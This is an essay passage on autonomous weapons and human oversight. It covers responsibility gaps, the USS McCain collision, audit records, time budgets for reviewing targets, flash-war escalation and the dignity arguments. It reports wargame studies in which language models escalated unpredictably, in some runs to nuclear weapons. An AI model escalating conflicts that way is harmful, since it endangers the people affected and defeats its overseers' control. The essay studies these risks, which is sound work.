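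He also argues that a commander or operator need not lose their job over a mistaken strike. This is reasonable if the army wants people to report mishaps, since people are more likely to report them when punishment isn't automatic. But an inquiry into what went wrong may need different rules from one that decides whom to punish, because witnesses will be less candid in the second.

### Who answers for the school bus?

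The arguments about the gap are easier to settle for particular versions of the strike.

The reply about deployment succeeds if the commander had read the test results, knew when the school bus used the road and launched B for a full hour at that time. She is then morally responsible for imposing a risk that she knew about and could have reduced, and the military may also discipline her. A war-crimes conviction is less certain, because knowing about an 11% risk is very different from knowing that the deaths would occur.

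Suppose instead that the manufacturer found the problem with buses in its tests and left it out of the manual. The commander could not have known about the problem, but the manufacturer knew, so there is no moral gap. There may still be a legal gap, because the law of war crimes applies more easily to a soldier's decision to attack than to an engineer's omission several years earlier.

In another version, everyone makes a small, understandable mistake. The testers accepted an error rate that was fine for empty desert. The officials who bought B didn't ask where the army would use it, and intelligence staff marked the road as closed using a report from the previous day. Perhaps none of these mistakes is serious enough for a conviction or even much blame. A court can still hold the state responsible, because it can judge the precautions of the state's forces as a whole.

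The gap argument is strongest when everyone acted well. The tests were thorough, the commander chose a short search on a normally empty road, and after a landslide diverted the bus, a rare combination of paint, shadow and dust caused the software to misidentify it. Nobody deserves blame, but a defender of autonomous weapons can answer that the same is true of some honest mistakes by human soldiers. That answer works if a careful gunner would have made the same mistake. But if the bus was yellow and clearly marked, and any gunner who fired on it in daylight would have been culpable, then using B means that nobody is culpable for a death that is no less wrong.

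Sparrow is therefore right about some strikes, though his argument is stronger against criminal liability than against moral or state responsibility. But this doesn't make every use of B wrong. An army can make such strikes rarer by testing B more thoroughly and restricting its use, and its government can promise in advance to compensate victims even if no one was at fault.

### Blame without power

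The opposite failure is to blame someone too easily. Suppose the link to B was still up, but the picture reached the operator only two seconds before impact. He did nothing, and the inquiry faults him for not calling B off because, on paper, he was the last person who could have stopped the strike.

Crootof and colleagues use two terms for people in his position. A "liability sponge", a phrase from Madeleine Clare Elish and Tim Hwang, is a human who absorbs legal and moral liability for an accident, possibly without having had any real ability to affect the outcome. A "moral crumple zone", Elish's term, is a human who protects the technological system by taking the blame, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver by taking the force of a crash. The people who designed, bought and deployed the system escape blame too, although some of them may have been better placed to prevent the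 accident. Crootof and colleagues add that American judges regularly attribute liability for accidents with robots to the human in the loop.

They write that a doctor whose software only supplies information, by contrast, still makes the final decision about the patient and is responsible for it.

Their military example is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. In their account, the captain ran an error-prone new navigation system in manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. Steering control then moved from one helmsman's station to another, and neither helmsman noticed because the notification was in tiny type. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. Nobody responsible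 for developing or deploying the technology is known to have faced consequences.

According to the Navy's own *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017), the captain saw at 5:19 in the morning that the helmsman was having trouble steering and controlling the speed at the same time, so he ordered another sailor to take over the throttles. During the change, steering control moved to that sailor's station as well, and the helmsman thought he had lost steering. The rudder had returned to the centre, and the ship began to drift left. The captain gave the order to slow down, but the second sailor slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, and the other continued at 20 knots for another 68 seconds. This turned the ship further left, into the tanker's path. The crew regained steering about three minutes after the helmsman had reported losing it, too late to avoid the collision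 at about 5:24.

Findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the civilian agency that investigates transport accidents in the United States, support Crootof and colleagues on the technology. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the backup manual mode had removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of steering. Naval Technology quotes the NTSB as also finding that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely. ProPublica journalists built a replica of the controls and found it easy to miss which station controlled the steering.

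The official record is more complicated than the story about the captain. Navy Times (2018) reported that the Navy had dropped the homicide charge before his trial. He pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction of duty resulting in death. According to the Associated Press (2018), he was sentenced to a letter of reprimand and the loss of $2,000 a month in pay for three months, and he agreed to request retirement. Others also faced consequences. A chief petty officer pleaded guilty at a separate court-martial, and the Navy relieved the vice admiral in charge of the 7th Fleet after this and another collision, as Connecticut Public (2017) reported.

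The captain deserved some of the blame, because he chose to rearrange the controls in one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and the NTSB found that doing this close to other ships had increased the risk. But the NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to poor training and procedures. The Navy's own summary listed three causes, all of them about what the crew did or didn't know. The McCain is a good example of too much blame falling on the people nearest the accident, although the captain was not punished for something entirely beyond his control. Because the steering system was not autonomous, the case is evidence about how institutions assign blame for complicated machines, not about autonomous weapons in particular.

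To help avoid this mistake, an inquiry can ask whether another competent person with the same training, screen and time would probably have prevented the harm. For B's operator, who had two seconds, the answer is no, so the inquiry should turn to whoever decided that two seconds was enough.

### Explanation and responsibility

Making a system easier to explain may make it harder to say who is responsible for its output. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) reach this conclusion in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, using a model from the theory of computation. They treat a system with a human in it as a machine that can pause at certain points to consult an "oracle", here a person. A question to the person counts as a "real query" only if the possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs, and the power to halt the machine does not count.

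This gives three main arrangements. In "trivial monitoring", the machine makes no real queries, and the person can only let it continue or stop it. The machine computes a total function, so its output, if there is one, doesn't depend on the person. An example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In an "endpoint action", the machine makes exactly one real query and outputs the answer, as when the planner offers several routes and the driver chooses one. This is called a many-one reduction. In an "involved interaction", the machine makes more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance, and continues to compute between the answers, as when the driver and planner work out the journey together. This is a Turing reduction.

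By this standard, an analyst who approves or rejects a single target from program C is only a trivial monitor, even though military writers would say she is in the loop. If the program lists five candidate houses and she picks one, her choice is an endpoint action. She has an involved interaction if she narrows the search to one district, asks for recent phone data, rules out two houses and has the program search again.

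The involved interaction is the easiest to explain. Each query gives the analyst some idea of what the program is doing at that step, so one large black box becomes a chain of smaller ones. But if the final target is wrong after twelve exchanges, it may be hard to tell whether the mistake came from the analyst's fourth answer, her ninth, or the program's work in between. With the endpoint action, everyone can see that she chose the house, but she may have no idea why the program offered those five options.

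Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but it may be less severe in some systems than in others. If program C stores all its data and every exchange, investigators can rerun it with the fourth answer changed and see whether it arrives at the same house. This won't settle every case, since two answers may matter only in combination. But it would be fairer than blaming the analyst who made one visible choice from a list she didn't understand, because the person who is easiest to hold responsible may have the least information.

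The trade-off matters for American policy because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires technology that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Deveraux doubts that it will always be feasible to explain modern machine learning. He expects that policy may have to rely more on auditing after the event, which makes the quality of the records more important.

### Whom do people blame?

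Institutions may also come under pressure from a public that wants somebody to punish. For the 2024 study *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a case, based on Sparrow's, in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it.

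This suggests a danger different from the moral crumple zone, in which, by Elish's account, the nearest human takes the blame instead of the technology. In Kneer and Christen's experiment, participants shifted some of the blame from the humans to the technology. Both could happen after the same strike, with the public angry at "the killer drone" while the army disciplines its operator. In either case, people pay little attention to the officials who bought the weapon or approved its use.

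The participants judged a short fictional story and knew what the machine had done. Investigators in a real inquiry start without that knowledge, and their first accounts often come from the organisation they are investigating. The study is evidence of people's inclination to blame, but much weaker evidence of how a court or military board with a full record would decide.

### What the record must contain

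Deveraux wants an investigation to cover the whole mission, including how staff processed information and identified targets, why they chose that weapon and who made the final decision. He quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who lists possible causes of unintended attacks, including faulty design, inadequate testing, poor training, faulty intelligence and enemy action. Each would lead an investigator to different people, so the investigator needs records that distinguish the causes. For the school bus, those records might include the following.

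| Possible cause | Records needed | Who might have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty design or testing | Software version, known faults, test results for buses and other civilian vehicles | Designers, testers and the officials who accepted B |
| Poor training | Course content, certificates, instruction on lost links | Whoever set the training or sent unqualified staff |
| Faulty intelligence | Reports on traffic and civilians, with the time of each | Intelligence staff |
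| Poor decision to launch | Limits on area, time and targets; legal advice; name of the person who approved them | Commander |
| Operator error | What the screen showed and when; every command sent | Operator or console designer |
| Malfunction | Sensor images, match scores, position, maintenance history | Manufacturer or maintenance crew |
| Enemy interference | Signal strength, signs of jamming or false data | Possibly nobody on the attacking side, unless they should have expected it |

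Some of these records are hard to get from B, because it sends no images without its link, and hitting a target destroys its memory unless the designer has protected it. But an army can store every record from before the launch somewhere safe, so that investigators can use them even if they recover no images from B. These earlier records matter most for judging the commander, because they show what she knew when she could still have refused.

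The times in a log matter as much as its contents. If the log shows only that the operator received a picture and did not abort the attack, he looks negligent. If it also shows that the picture arrived two seconds before impact, investigators have a reason to examine the link and the console.

The unit that carried out the strike shouldn't be able to alter the record or decide alone who sees it. The two accounts of the McCain collision show how much may depend on the investigator. An army will have legitimate secrets, such as how B recognises vehicles, but it could give cleared outside investigators access to the data without publishing it.

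Deveraux suggests that units could report each use of an autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon could keep a database of mishaps like the one it has for aviation safety. The routine reports are valuable because accident records alone can't give an error rate. Five attacks on civilian vehicles are a 10% error rate in 50 launches, but 0.1% in 5,000. If an army records only the strikes that draw complaints, it can't tell its next commander how often B goes wrong, and if B then hits another bus, she can truthfully say she didn't know the risk.

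## Slowing decisions down

An army can also put a person into the system because people are slow and it wants the delay. Correction and accountability take time too, but only because a person needs it to find an error or form a judgment that someone can later answer for. Deliberate delay would keep some of its value even if the machine never made a mistake.

Even if every building on program C's list were a military objective and every estimate of civilian harm were right, the commander might still have good reasons not to attack all 400 by midnight. An ally might object to one, a mediator might be about to announce a ceasefire, or the commander might begin to doubt that the campaign is achieving anything. Slowing the attacks could be called a broader kind of correction, though nobody can tell in advance what the extra time will be useful for, whereas an analyst checking for errors knows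 what she is looking for.

Delay can apply to a single attack or to a whole conflict. Delaying an attack gives a person time to doubt the decision, consult someone or call it off. Slowing a conflict gives political leaders time to notice that two forces are exchanging fire and to halt them. An army can do either without the other. With hundreds of analysts, an army could spend an hour on every target while the war still escalated quickly. A six-hour pause between waves of attacks would give leaders time to negotiate even if nobody had looked closely at any target.

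### Desirable inefficiency

The idea comes partly from computing, where engineers normally treat slowness as a fault. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects examples of systems that their designers made slow on purpose. The stock exchange IEX, for example, sends all trading messages through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable coiled in a box the size of a shoebox, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. IEX wants this delay to stop high-speed traders from spotting someone else's pending order and driving up the price before it goes through. Those traders replied that IEX was the one being unfair.

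Ohm and Frankle define a desirably inefficient system as one that spends more time, energy or space than it needs on a basic problem to solve a related, "enhanced" one. A machine can measure success at the basic problem, such as passing messages between traders, but success at the enhanced problem, such as fair trading, requires human judgment. They exclude ordinary trade-offs, like a large car that burns more fuel because it carries more luggage.

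They expect economists to object that the delay is an efficient way to solve the second, enhanced problem. This objection is useful for weapons because an army must then say what the enhanced problem is. Program C's basic problem is to produce a list of approved targets, and its enhanced problem might be to produce a list that somebody had a real chance to reject.

The IEX box delays trades without a human operator, so slowing a machine does not in itself require a person. Crootof and colleagues cite the article, but in their friction role a person causes the delay. Even someone who approved a trade in one second would delay it almost 3,000 times as long as the cable does. If an army wants only delay, though, a timer is cheaper than an analyst and does not speed up with practice. An analyst is worth having if she can use the time and has the authority to extend it.

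Crootof and colleagues add that people can also slow the adoption of automated systems, for instance by making them less compatible with one another. If program C could not send coordinates directly to a weapon, a soldier would have to enter them by hand, which would slow the whole process but cause occasional typing errors.

### How much time each target gets

Suppose 20 analysts review program C's proposals on a 10-hour shift. Together they have 20 × 10 × 60 = 12,000 minutes. If the program proposes 400 targets a day, each target gets 30 minutes of an analyst's time, and if it proposes 1,000, each gets 12. The table also covers the case where a second analyst reviews every target independently, and shows the time available to two legal advisers who see the whole list.

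| Targets per day | One analyst per target | Two analysts per target, time for each | Two legal advisers sharing the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 400 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 2,000 | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 36 seconds |

These figures are upper limits, because nobody works for ten hours without a break. They are also averages. If 50 of the 400 targets are difficult and take two hours each, they use up half the shift, and the other 350 get about 17 minutes each.

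Faster software therefore shortens each review unless the army also adds people. The army would need 50 analysts to give each of 1,000 targets a half-hour review. Even with more analysts, the legal advisers would still have 72 seconds per target. If the same 20 analysts instead spent 20 seconds on each target, the pace that some officers reported for Lavender, they could review 36,000 targets in one shift.

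### Devices that force a pause

The simplest method is a compulsory waiting time. Suppose the army forbids attacking a target until 30 minutes after program C proposes it. With 1,000 targets a day, each still gets only 12 minutes of an analyst's attention and spends the other 18 in a queue. The army also attacks as many targets as before, only half an hour later. The wait does give a commander or an ally a chance to object.

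Ohm and Frankle describe a more refined delay, in which a smartphone locks its user out for longer after each wrong passcode. This barely affects an owner who mistypes once but stops a thief who has to try thousands of codes. They also stress that a regulator can adjust a delay, starting with a mild one and reviewing it every six months. An army could likewise lengthen program C's waiting time after each mistaken strike. But the phone lock works whether or not anyone thinks during the delay, so its success is poor evidence that soldiers would use a delay to reconsider.

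A second approver gives the first one somebody to consult. The best-known support for this comes from nuclear weapons. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, recall that both the United States and the Soviet Union received false warnings of nuclear attack several times. The causes included sunlight reflected off clouds and training tapes accidentally fed into the warning system. Each time, people checked again and held back. They had time because ballistic missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, and bombers several hours.

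These cases show that a second check can work when people have minutes to make it, but not how often it works. There are few such cases, and a failure might have left nobody alive to record it. The officers were also facing a rare and terrifying alarm, whereas the second analyst at program C is looking at the day's 600th building. The army gave her six minutes by cutting her colleague's time from twelve minutes to six.

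Legal review slows an attack because someone who did not choose the target has to consider it. When the list of proposed targets is long, the adviser has a strong incentive to approve whole categories of target instead of individual ones. One opinion on "vehicles of this type on the northern road" might cover a hundred attacks, and the hundredth would not be delayed. To find out whether legal review still changes anything, an army could record the share of proposed attacks that advisers alter or stop, and check whether it falls on days when the list is long.

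Unlike a waiting time, a daily limit on the number of targets can guarantee analysts an average amount of time for each one. A limit of 400 gives 20 analysts an average of 30 minutes per target, and it also slows the campaign. Stock exchanges use a related device, the circuit breaker, which suspends trading when prices move too violently. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices in New York collapsed until circuit breakers stopped the slide. The authorities have since improved these mechanisms, but Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that people still disputed whether the breakers could prevent another large crash, and that small crashes and interventions were happening every day.

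The flash crash is good evidence that a forced halt can interrupt a runaway process, but weaker evidence about whether an army would keep to its own limit on targets. Staff could get around the limit by counting a compound of twelve buildings as one target. A commander would also be most tempted to suspend the limit on the first day of a war, when the target list is longest and the analysts have the least time.

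The last device is an interface that hides the machine's answer until the analyst has given her own. It delays her at the point where she would otherwise just agree. In the experiments described earlier, answering first helped trainee teachers but not Holbrook's drone operators, so the device probably works best when the analyst can examine real evidence before she answers.

Analysts can tell from a building's presence on program C's list that the program has proposed it as a target. The army could therefore mix in decoys, places the program had not proposed, and show every entry without a score. The analysts could then no longer assume that every entry was a target, though adding 100 decoys to 400 proposals would cut their time for each from 30 minutes to 24.

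### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The American strikes on Iran in 2026 raised the question of how fast decisions are made in a real war. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, wrote in March that the American military was still using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in its war on Iran, and would reportedly continue until it had phased the model out. Varella coordinates the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. She describes this as part of the use of AI for weapons targeting, but doesn't specify which tasks the model performed, how many targets it helped to propose or how many people reviewed them.

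She is more definite about what the American government and Anthropic said. Anthropic prohibits the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight, and had refused to change its terms under government pressure. If the military kept to those terms, Claude's role in targeting resembled program C more than munition B. At the Geneva talks that month, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

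None of this shows how much time anyone spent on a target in Iran. The American wording sets no minimum time, so an adviser could meet it by acting with good faith and care for 72 seconds. "Human control", the phrase that most other states prefer, sets no minimum either.

Applying the arithmetic requires the number of targets that the software proposed each day and the number of people who reviewed them. The number of targets struck is a poor substitute. When planners have prepared for a war for months, many of the first day's targets come from files that staff built and checked long before, so 1,000 strikes in a day would not prove that anyone had reviewed 1,000 targets that day. The count becomes more informative as the prepared files run out. If an army with 20 reviewers then attacked 1,000 newly proposed targets a day, the reviewers could not have averaged more than 12 minutes on each.

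### When automated forces react to each other

The case for slowing a whole conflict rests on what might happen if both sides have autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Stability*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, mentions the fear that the speed of these weapons could set off "flash wars" that nobody intended.

Altmann and Sauer give the fullest version of the argument. They describe a severe crisis in which two countries have swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Each swarm's software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. It might evade or counterattack. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden movement or a malfunction could therefore start the shooting, and each swarm would then react to the other's reactions. Neither side can test beforehand how the two swarms would interact,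 because enemies do not train their software together.

The flash crash is not the only accident of this kind in civilian life. In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook was listed at $23.7 million. The price rose for weeks before one of the sellers stepped in, and nobody had bought the book. In the markets, an authority with power over every trader could impose a halt, but no authority has that power over two states in a crisis.

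Requiring human approval could sharply reduce how far a conflict escalates before leaders can talk. If each side's weapons react to the other's last move in two seconds, and leaders need ten minutes to learn of the first shot and reach each other by telephone, the two sides will have made about 300 moves by then. If one side instead requires five minutes of human approval before each of its moves, while the other still reacts in two seconds, the two sides together will have made no more than four.

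A waiting time helps here because each move in the exchange is a response to the one before. It did not reduce program C's daily total because the targets on C's list don't depend on one another, so they can all wait at once. One cautious side can also slow the exchange without the other's agreement, but only while the other side is reacting. An enemy who has decided to attack will not wait for a reply, and may attack sooner if it knows that its opponent needs five minutes.

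Both authors belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and want a ban, but do not claim that swarms would always escalate. They accept that the danger would not arise in this form if one side had no autonomous weapons. They show that such an exchange could happen, through a mechanism already familiar from markets, but not how likely it is.

### What wargames have found

Wargames offer a limited test. In one that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The report also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding adversaries' signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If so, when one side pulled its drones back to calm a crisis, the other side's weapons might treat the movement as a manoeuvre.

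RAND called the work exploratory, and a single game can't show how likely escalation is. The result may also reflect what League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe as a strong bias towards action that people have in wargames but not in reality. RAND's finding still gives planners a reason to prepare. Breaking Defense reported that a later game, run by the Center for a New American Security and Stanford's Hoover Institution, led to a call for Washington to lead in writing rules that would keep American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles from colliding or escalating a crisis.

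In more recent experiments, language models have played the leaders instead of the weapons. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five widely available models in a simulation and found that all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne later found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations.

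League and Dawson, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The players avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers instructed Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the players' assigned objective may matter more than any tendency in the model. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in more than one way. For example, their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The researchers say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

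League and Dawson's games ran in turns, so no player could act before the other had moved, and the danger that worried Altmann and Sauer could not arise. The experiments are therefore less relevant to slowing than they may seem. If anything, they show that a crisis can escalate one deliberate step at a time. In such a crisis, a delay would help only if someone used it to question the objective.

### Defences that cannot wait

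Gun A's operator can't consult anyone about a drone that will hit the base in 20 seconds. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that militaries already let some defences run without human decisions because missiles and mortar shells leave no time for them. They also accept that a weapon has a clear tactical advantage over a slower, remotely controlled one if it needs no signal from an operator. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority only for things that happen faster than humans can react. He conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

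One reply is to move the delay to the decision to activate the weapon. Gun A's commander can take an hour in the morning to decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, which part of the sky it should cover, what it may shoot at and when the permission expires. The gun then fires as fast as it can, so the base is no less safe, and a person has still made a slow decision about the use of force.

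This works well for a gun that shoots only at drones already heading for the base, in a place where friendly and civilian aircraft don't fly. It works less well if the threat never goes away, because the commander then renews the permission every morning, and after a month she signs it without using the hour to decide. If she leaves the gun switched off to avoid this, a surprise attack brings back the original problem, because she doesn't have an hour to decide.

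The reply also does little about two forces whose weapons react to each other. According to Altmann and Sauer, some existing defences automatically target the source of incoming fire. If two hostile bases both have such weapons, their commanders may each spend hours deciding whether to activate them, but the exchange that follows a false alarm will be just as fast. To slow it, the commanders would have to forbid automatic return fire, so that a gun could destroy an incoming shell but only a person could order an attack on whoever had fired it.

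Switching weapons to automatic mode can make a crisis worse. Players in RAND's game changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, so a commander who switches only as a precaution may alarm the other side. A commander who waits until the crisis is serious to decide will send that signal at the worst moment.

For program C, a slow decision at activation can't replace slow decisions about individual targets, because switching the program on doesn't settle whether to strike any particular one. But most of its targets can wait. A bridge will still be there tomorrow, though a mobile missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes. If 100 of today's 1,000 proposals are fleeting and the other 900 are fixed, the army can review the fleeting ones now at 12 minutes each and spread the rest over three days. If no new proposals arrive, the 300 fixed targets it reviews today get 36 minutes each.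 The army loses the shock of hitting everything at once, which may be why its commander wanted 1,000 targets.

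## Protecting human dignity

Suppose munition B works perfectly. It finds an enemy troop carrier in the valley, no civilians are nearby, and the law allows the attack. The commander took a day to decide on the launch and is ready to answer for it. Nobody could complain about an uncorrected error, a malfunction, a lack of accountability or a rushed decision. Some people would still say that the attack wronged the soldiers in the carrier, because a machine picked them out and no human decided that they should die.

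The South African lawyer Christof Heyns (2017) argues for this view in detail in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. In 2013, as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, he had asked states to suspend the development and use of autonomous weapons until they agreed on how to deal with them. He separates the question "Can they do it?" from "Should they do it?" Better technology could change whether machines can follow the rules of targeting as well as people do, but even if they can, whether they should remains an open question. Heyns accepts that an army may kill enemy soldiers, but he denies that it may therefore let a machine choose which ones.

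"Dignity" is a vague word, and the bioethicist Ruth Macklin has called it a useless concept. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, the philosopher Leonard Kahn (2022) offers a workable definition. (He is not the Kahn of the West Point experiment.) He defines human dignity as the high moral standing people have because of valuable human features, above all the capacity to govern their lives by their own values. In his view, treating people as if they lacked those features violates their dignity.

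### Three arguments from dignity

In what can be called the recognition argument, a machine wrongs the people it kills because it cannot grasp what it takes from them:

1. Killing someone in war is justified only if a person has considered what the death means and judged it necessary in the case at hand.
2. A machine can match data to a profile, but it does not understand death or the value of a life.
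3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody else makes that judgment either.
4. The weapon therefore treats its target as an object to destroy, even if the attack is lawful.

The philosopher Peter Asaro made this a legal argument in 2012. According to Heyns, Asaro holds that international humanitarian law implicitly requires a deliberate human decision before anyone uses lethal force. A commander has no authority to kill without considering the decision herself, so she cannot delegate that authority to a machine. On this view, deaths without a human decision are "arbitrary" and so violate the right to life.

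Heyns supports the first premise with cases from outside war. Human rights bodies object to mandatory death sentences because the legislature has decided in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because of the dignity of the people on board. Heyns sees the same fault in programming a weapon to kill whoever fits a description. But these cases differ from combat, because a judge has the prisoner in front of her and time to hear him, and the airline passengers were innocent. Heyns himself notes that the law of war, unlike human rights law in peacetime, lets commanders attack whole categories of people because of their status.

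The mercy argument concerns what a human might do for the person in the sights:

1. The law allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants but doesn't oblige them to.
2. Human beings sometimes hold back, and a target can hope that this one will.
3. A weapon that attacks everything that fits its profile removes that possibility.
4. People are owed a decision-maker who could hesitate or spare them, so the weapon wrongs them.

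In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came across a damaged Allied B-17 bomber. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. According to Heyns, when humans use force, it must be legal and a human being must also think it warranted in that case. When an autonomous weapon uses force, only the legal requirement applies. The fourth premise is the doubtful one, because people usually think of mercy as a gift that nobody can claim. The argument works better if the target is owed only someone capable of mercy, rather than mercy itself.

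The society argument is about the side that uses the weapon:

1. People who kill, or who order others to, bear a moral cost, and they pass on what they have learned about war to their children and grandchildren.
2. This gives a society reasons to avoid war and a chance to correct itself.
3. If machines do the killing, fewer people bear the cost.
4. A society that automates killing therefore gives up part of its moral agency and weakens its own restraint.

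Heyns writes that autonomous weapons affect the dignity of the people in whose name an army uses them, because dignity includes making moral choices and taking responsibility for them. He also draws on the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which ties the value of one person's life to the value of other people's lives and refers to a right to a "dignified life".

### Does a human presence show respect in itself?

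Crootof and colleagues list a dignitary role for humans, which can take a strong or a weak form. In the strong form, a human's involvement shows respect even if it changes nothing. In the weak form, it shows respect only if the human does something further, such as deciding whether to spare the target. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether machines should make certain grave or irreversible decisions, and they say in a footnote that they generally can't agree with each other.

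Suppose an officer reviews munition B's choice of target 1,000 times and never disagrees. On the strong view, the army wrongs the people in all 1,000 vehicles if it removes her. On the weak view, whether it wrongs them depends on why she never disagreed. Removing her takes away a real chance of mercy if she studied each case and could have said no, but not if she would have approved anything.

The recognition argument fits the strong form better, because it requires someone to make the judgment, whatever the result. The mercy argument needs the weak form, because having a person involved helps the target only if that person can spare them. The society argument is compatible with either form.

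An engineer might try to satisfy the weak form without a human by programming munition B to spare one matching vehicle in every hundred, chosen at random. This would probably save more enemy soldiers than human mercy does, but hardly anyone would call it mercy. The argument must therefore depend on somebody responding to the particular people in the vehicle, not only on their odds of survival.

### Missiles, mines and artillery

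The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller attacks all these arguments in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He points out that armies have long killed without regard for the individual. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below. Soldiers using barrage fire shell an area without aiming at anyone in particular. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks any submarine within its range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine lay in deep water and launched a torpedo at any Soviet submarine its sonar recognised. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Heller quotes, likewise thinks that everything troubling about autonomous weapons could be present in conventional acts of war.

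Heller also argues that the machine decides nothing and only carries out rules that people gave it. When munition B destroys the troop carrier, the people who chose that class of target are the ones who decided to kill. If this is right, the third premise of the recognition argument is false.

One reply is to accept the comparison and condemn some of the older weapons too. That is plausible, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which kill whoever steps on them. But few people who object to autonomous weapons want to ban artillery.

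A better reply is that the older weapons usually involve more of a decision about the people under attack. The ICRC makes this point about intent, arguing that someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly which target it will attack, where, or when. Heller answers that a gunner often doesn't know either, but the difference in degree is large. A gunner who shells a ridge for five minutes has usually been told that enemy troops are on it. A helicopter crew drop a Mark 46 because their sonar has just detected something. A commander who sends munition B to search for an hour for any armoured vehicle may have no particular people in mind. Of Heller's examples, CAPTOR is the closest to munition B, but it was placed where nearly everything it could recognise was a warship.

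The recognition argument still holds against this objection if it requires only that somebody decide about a known group in a known place. It fails if it requires a separate decision about every individual, because hardly any modern weapon would meet that requirement.

The mercy argument is weaker. Birnbacher asks whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander could in principle show mercy, if nobody can realistically hope for it. Heyns replies that the chance of mercy has been small but never quite zero. That chance seems too small to justify condemning a weapon that replaces artillery, whose crews can't see whom they are hitting. It is a stronger objection to a weapon that replaces infantry or a drone whose pilot has been watching a man for an hour.

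This objection barely weakens the argument about society, because that argument concerns what happens as autonomous weapons accumulate. If long-range bombing has already made killing easier to ignore, that is a reason to worry about going further with autonomous weapons.

### Cruel and careless soldiers

Heller compares machines with real soldiers, whereas people who defend human decisions can easily compare them with an ideal one. He quotes a participant in drone warfare who compared it to a video game and said it could get "a little bloodthirsty". He cites research in which drone operators had far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder than soldiers in close combat. He also cites a list of 20 conflicts in which armed groups were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year in each. On one estimate he uses, 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification,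 which compassion can't prevent. About 90% of American soldiers in Vietnam reportedly fired at the enemy in combat.

Some people might even prefer a machine. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that a human killer adds to the horror, because the victim knows that this person could take pity and won't. The lawyer Jens David Ohlin notes that a machine would not kill out of hatred for someone's race or religion. (It could still pick people by biased data, as program C's scores showed.)

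The recognition argument fails in its simplest strong form, which treats a human presence as respectful in itself. On that view, a soldier who shot prisoners for fun would show them more respect than a machine that spared them. The argument has to require that the human make a serious judgment. That requirement rules out killing by a careless drone pilot as well as by an autonomous weapon, and a supporter can accept that. We can still blame the pilot for failing in a duty that the machine never had. But an army can no longer claim to respect its enemies merely because people do its killing.

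Soldiers' cruelty matters as much to the mercy argument as their kindness. Nobody has real figures on how often soldiers show either, but suppose that in 1,000 encounters they spare 20 enemy combatants they could lawfully have killed, and murder five prisoners in anger. Machines that followed the law perfectly would kill all 20 combatants but none of the prisoners. The soldiers leave 15 more people alive, but the prisoners had a right not to be killed and the combatants did not, so it is far from obvious that the soldiers' record is better.

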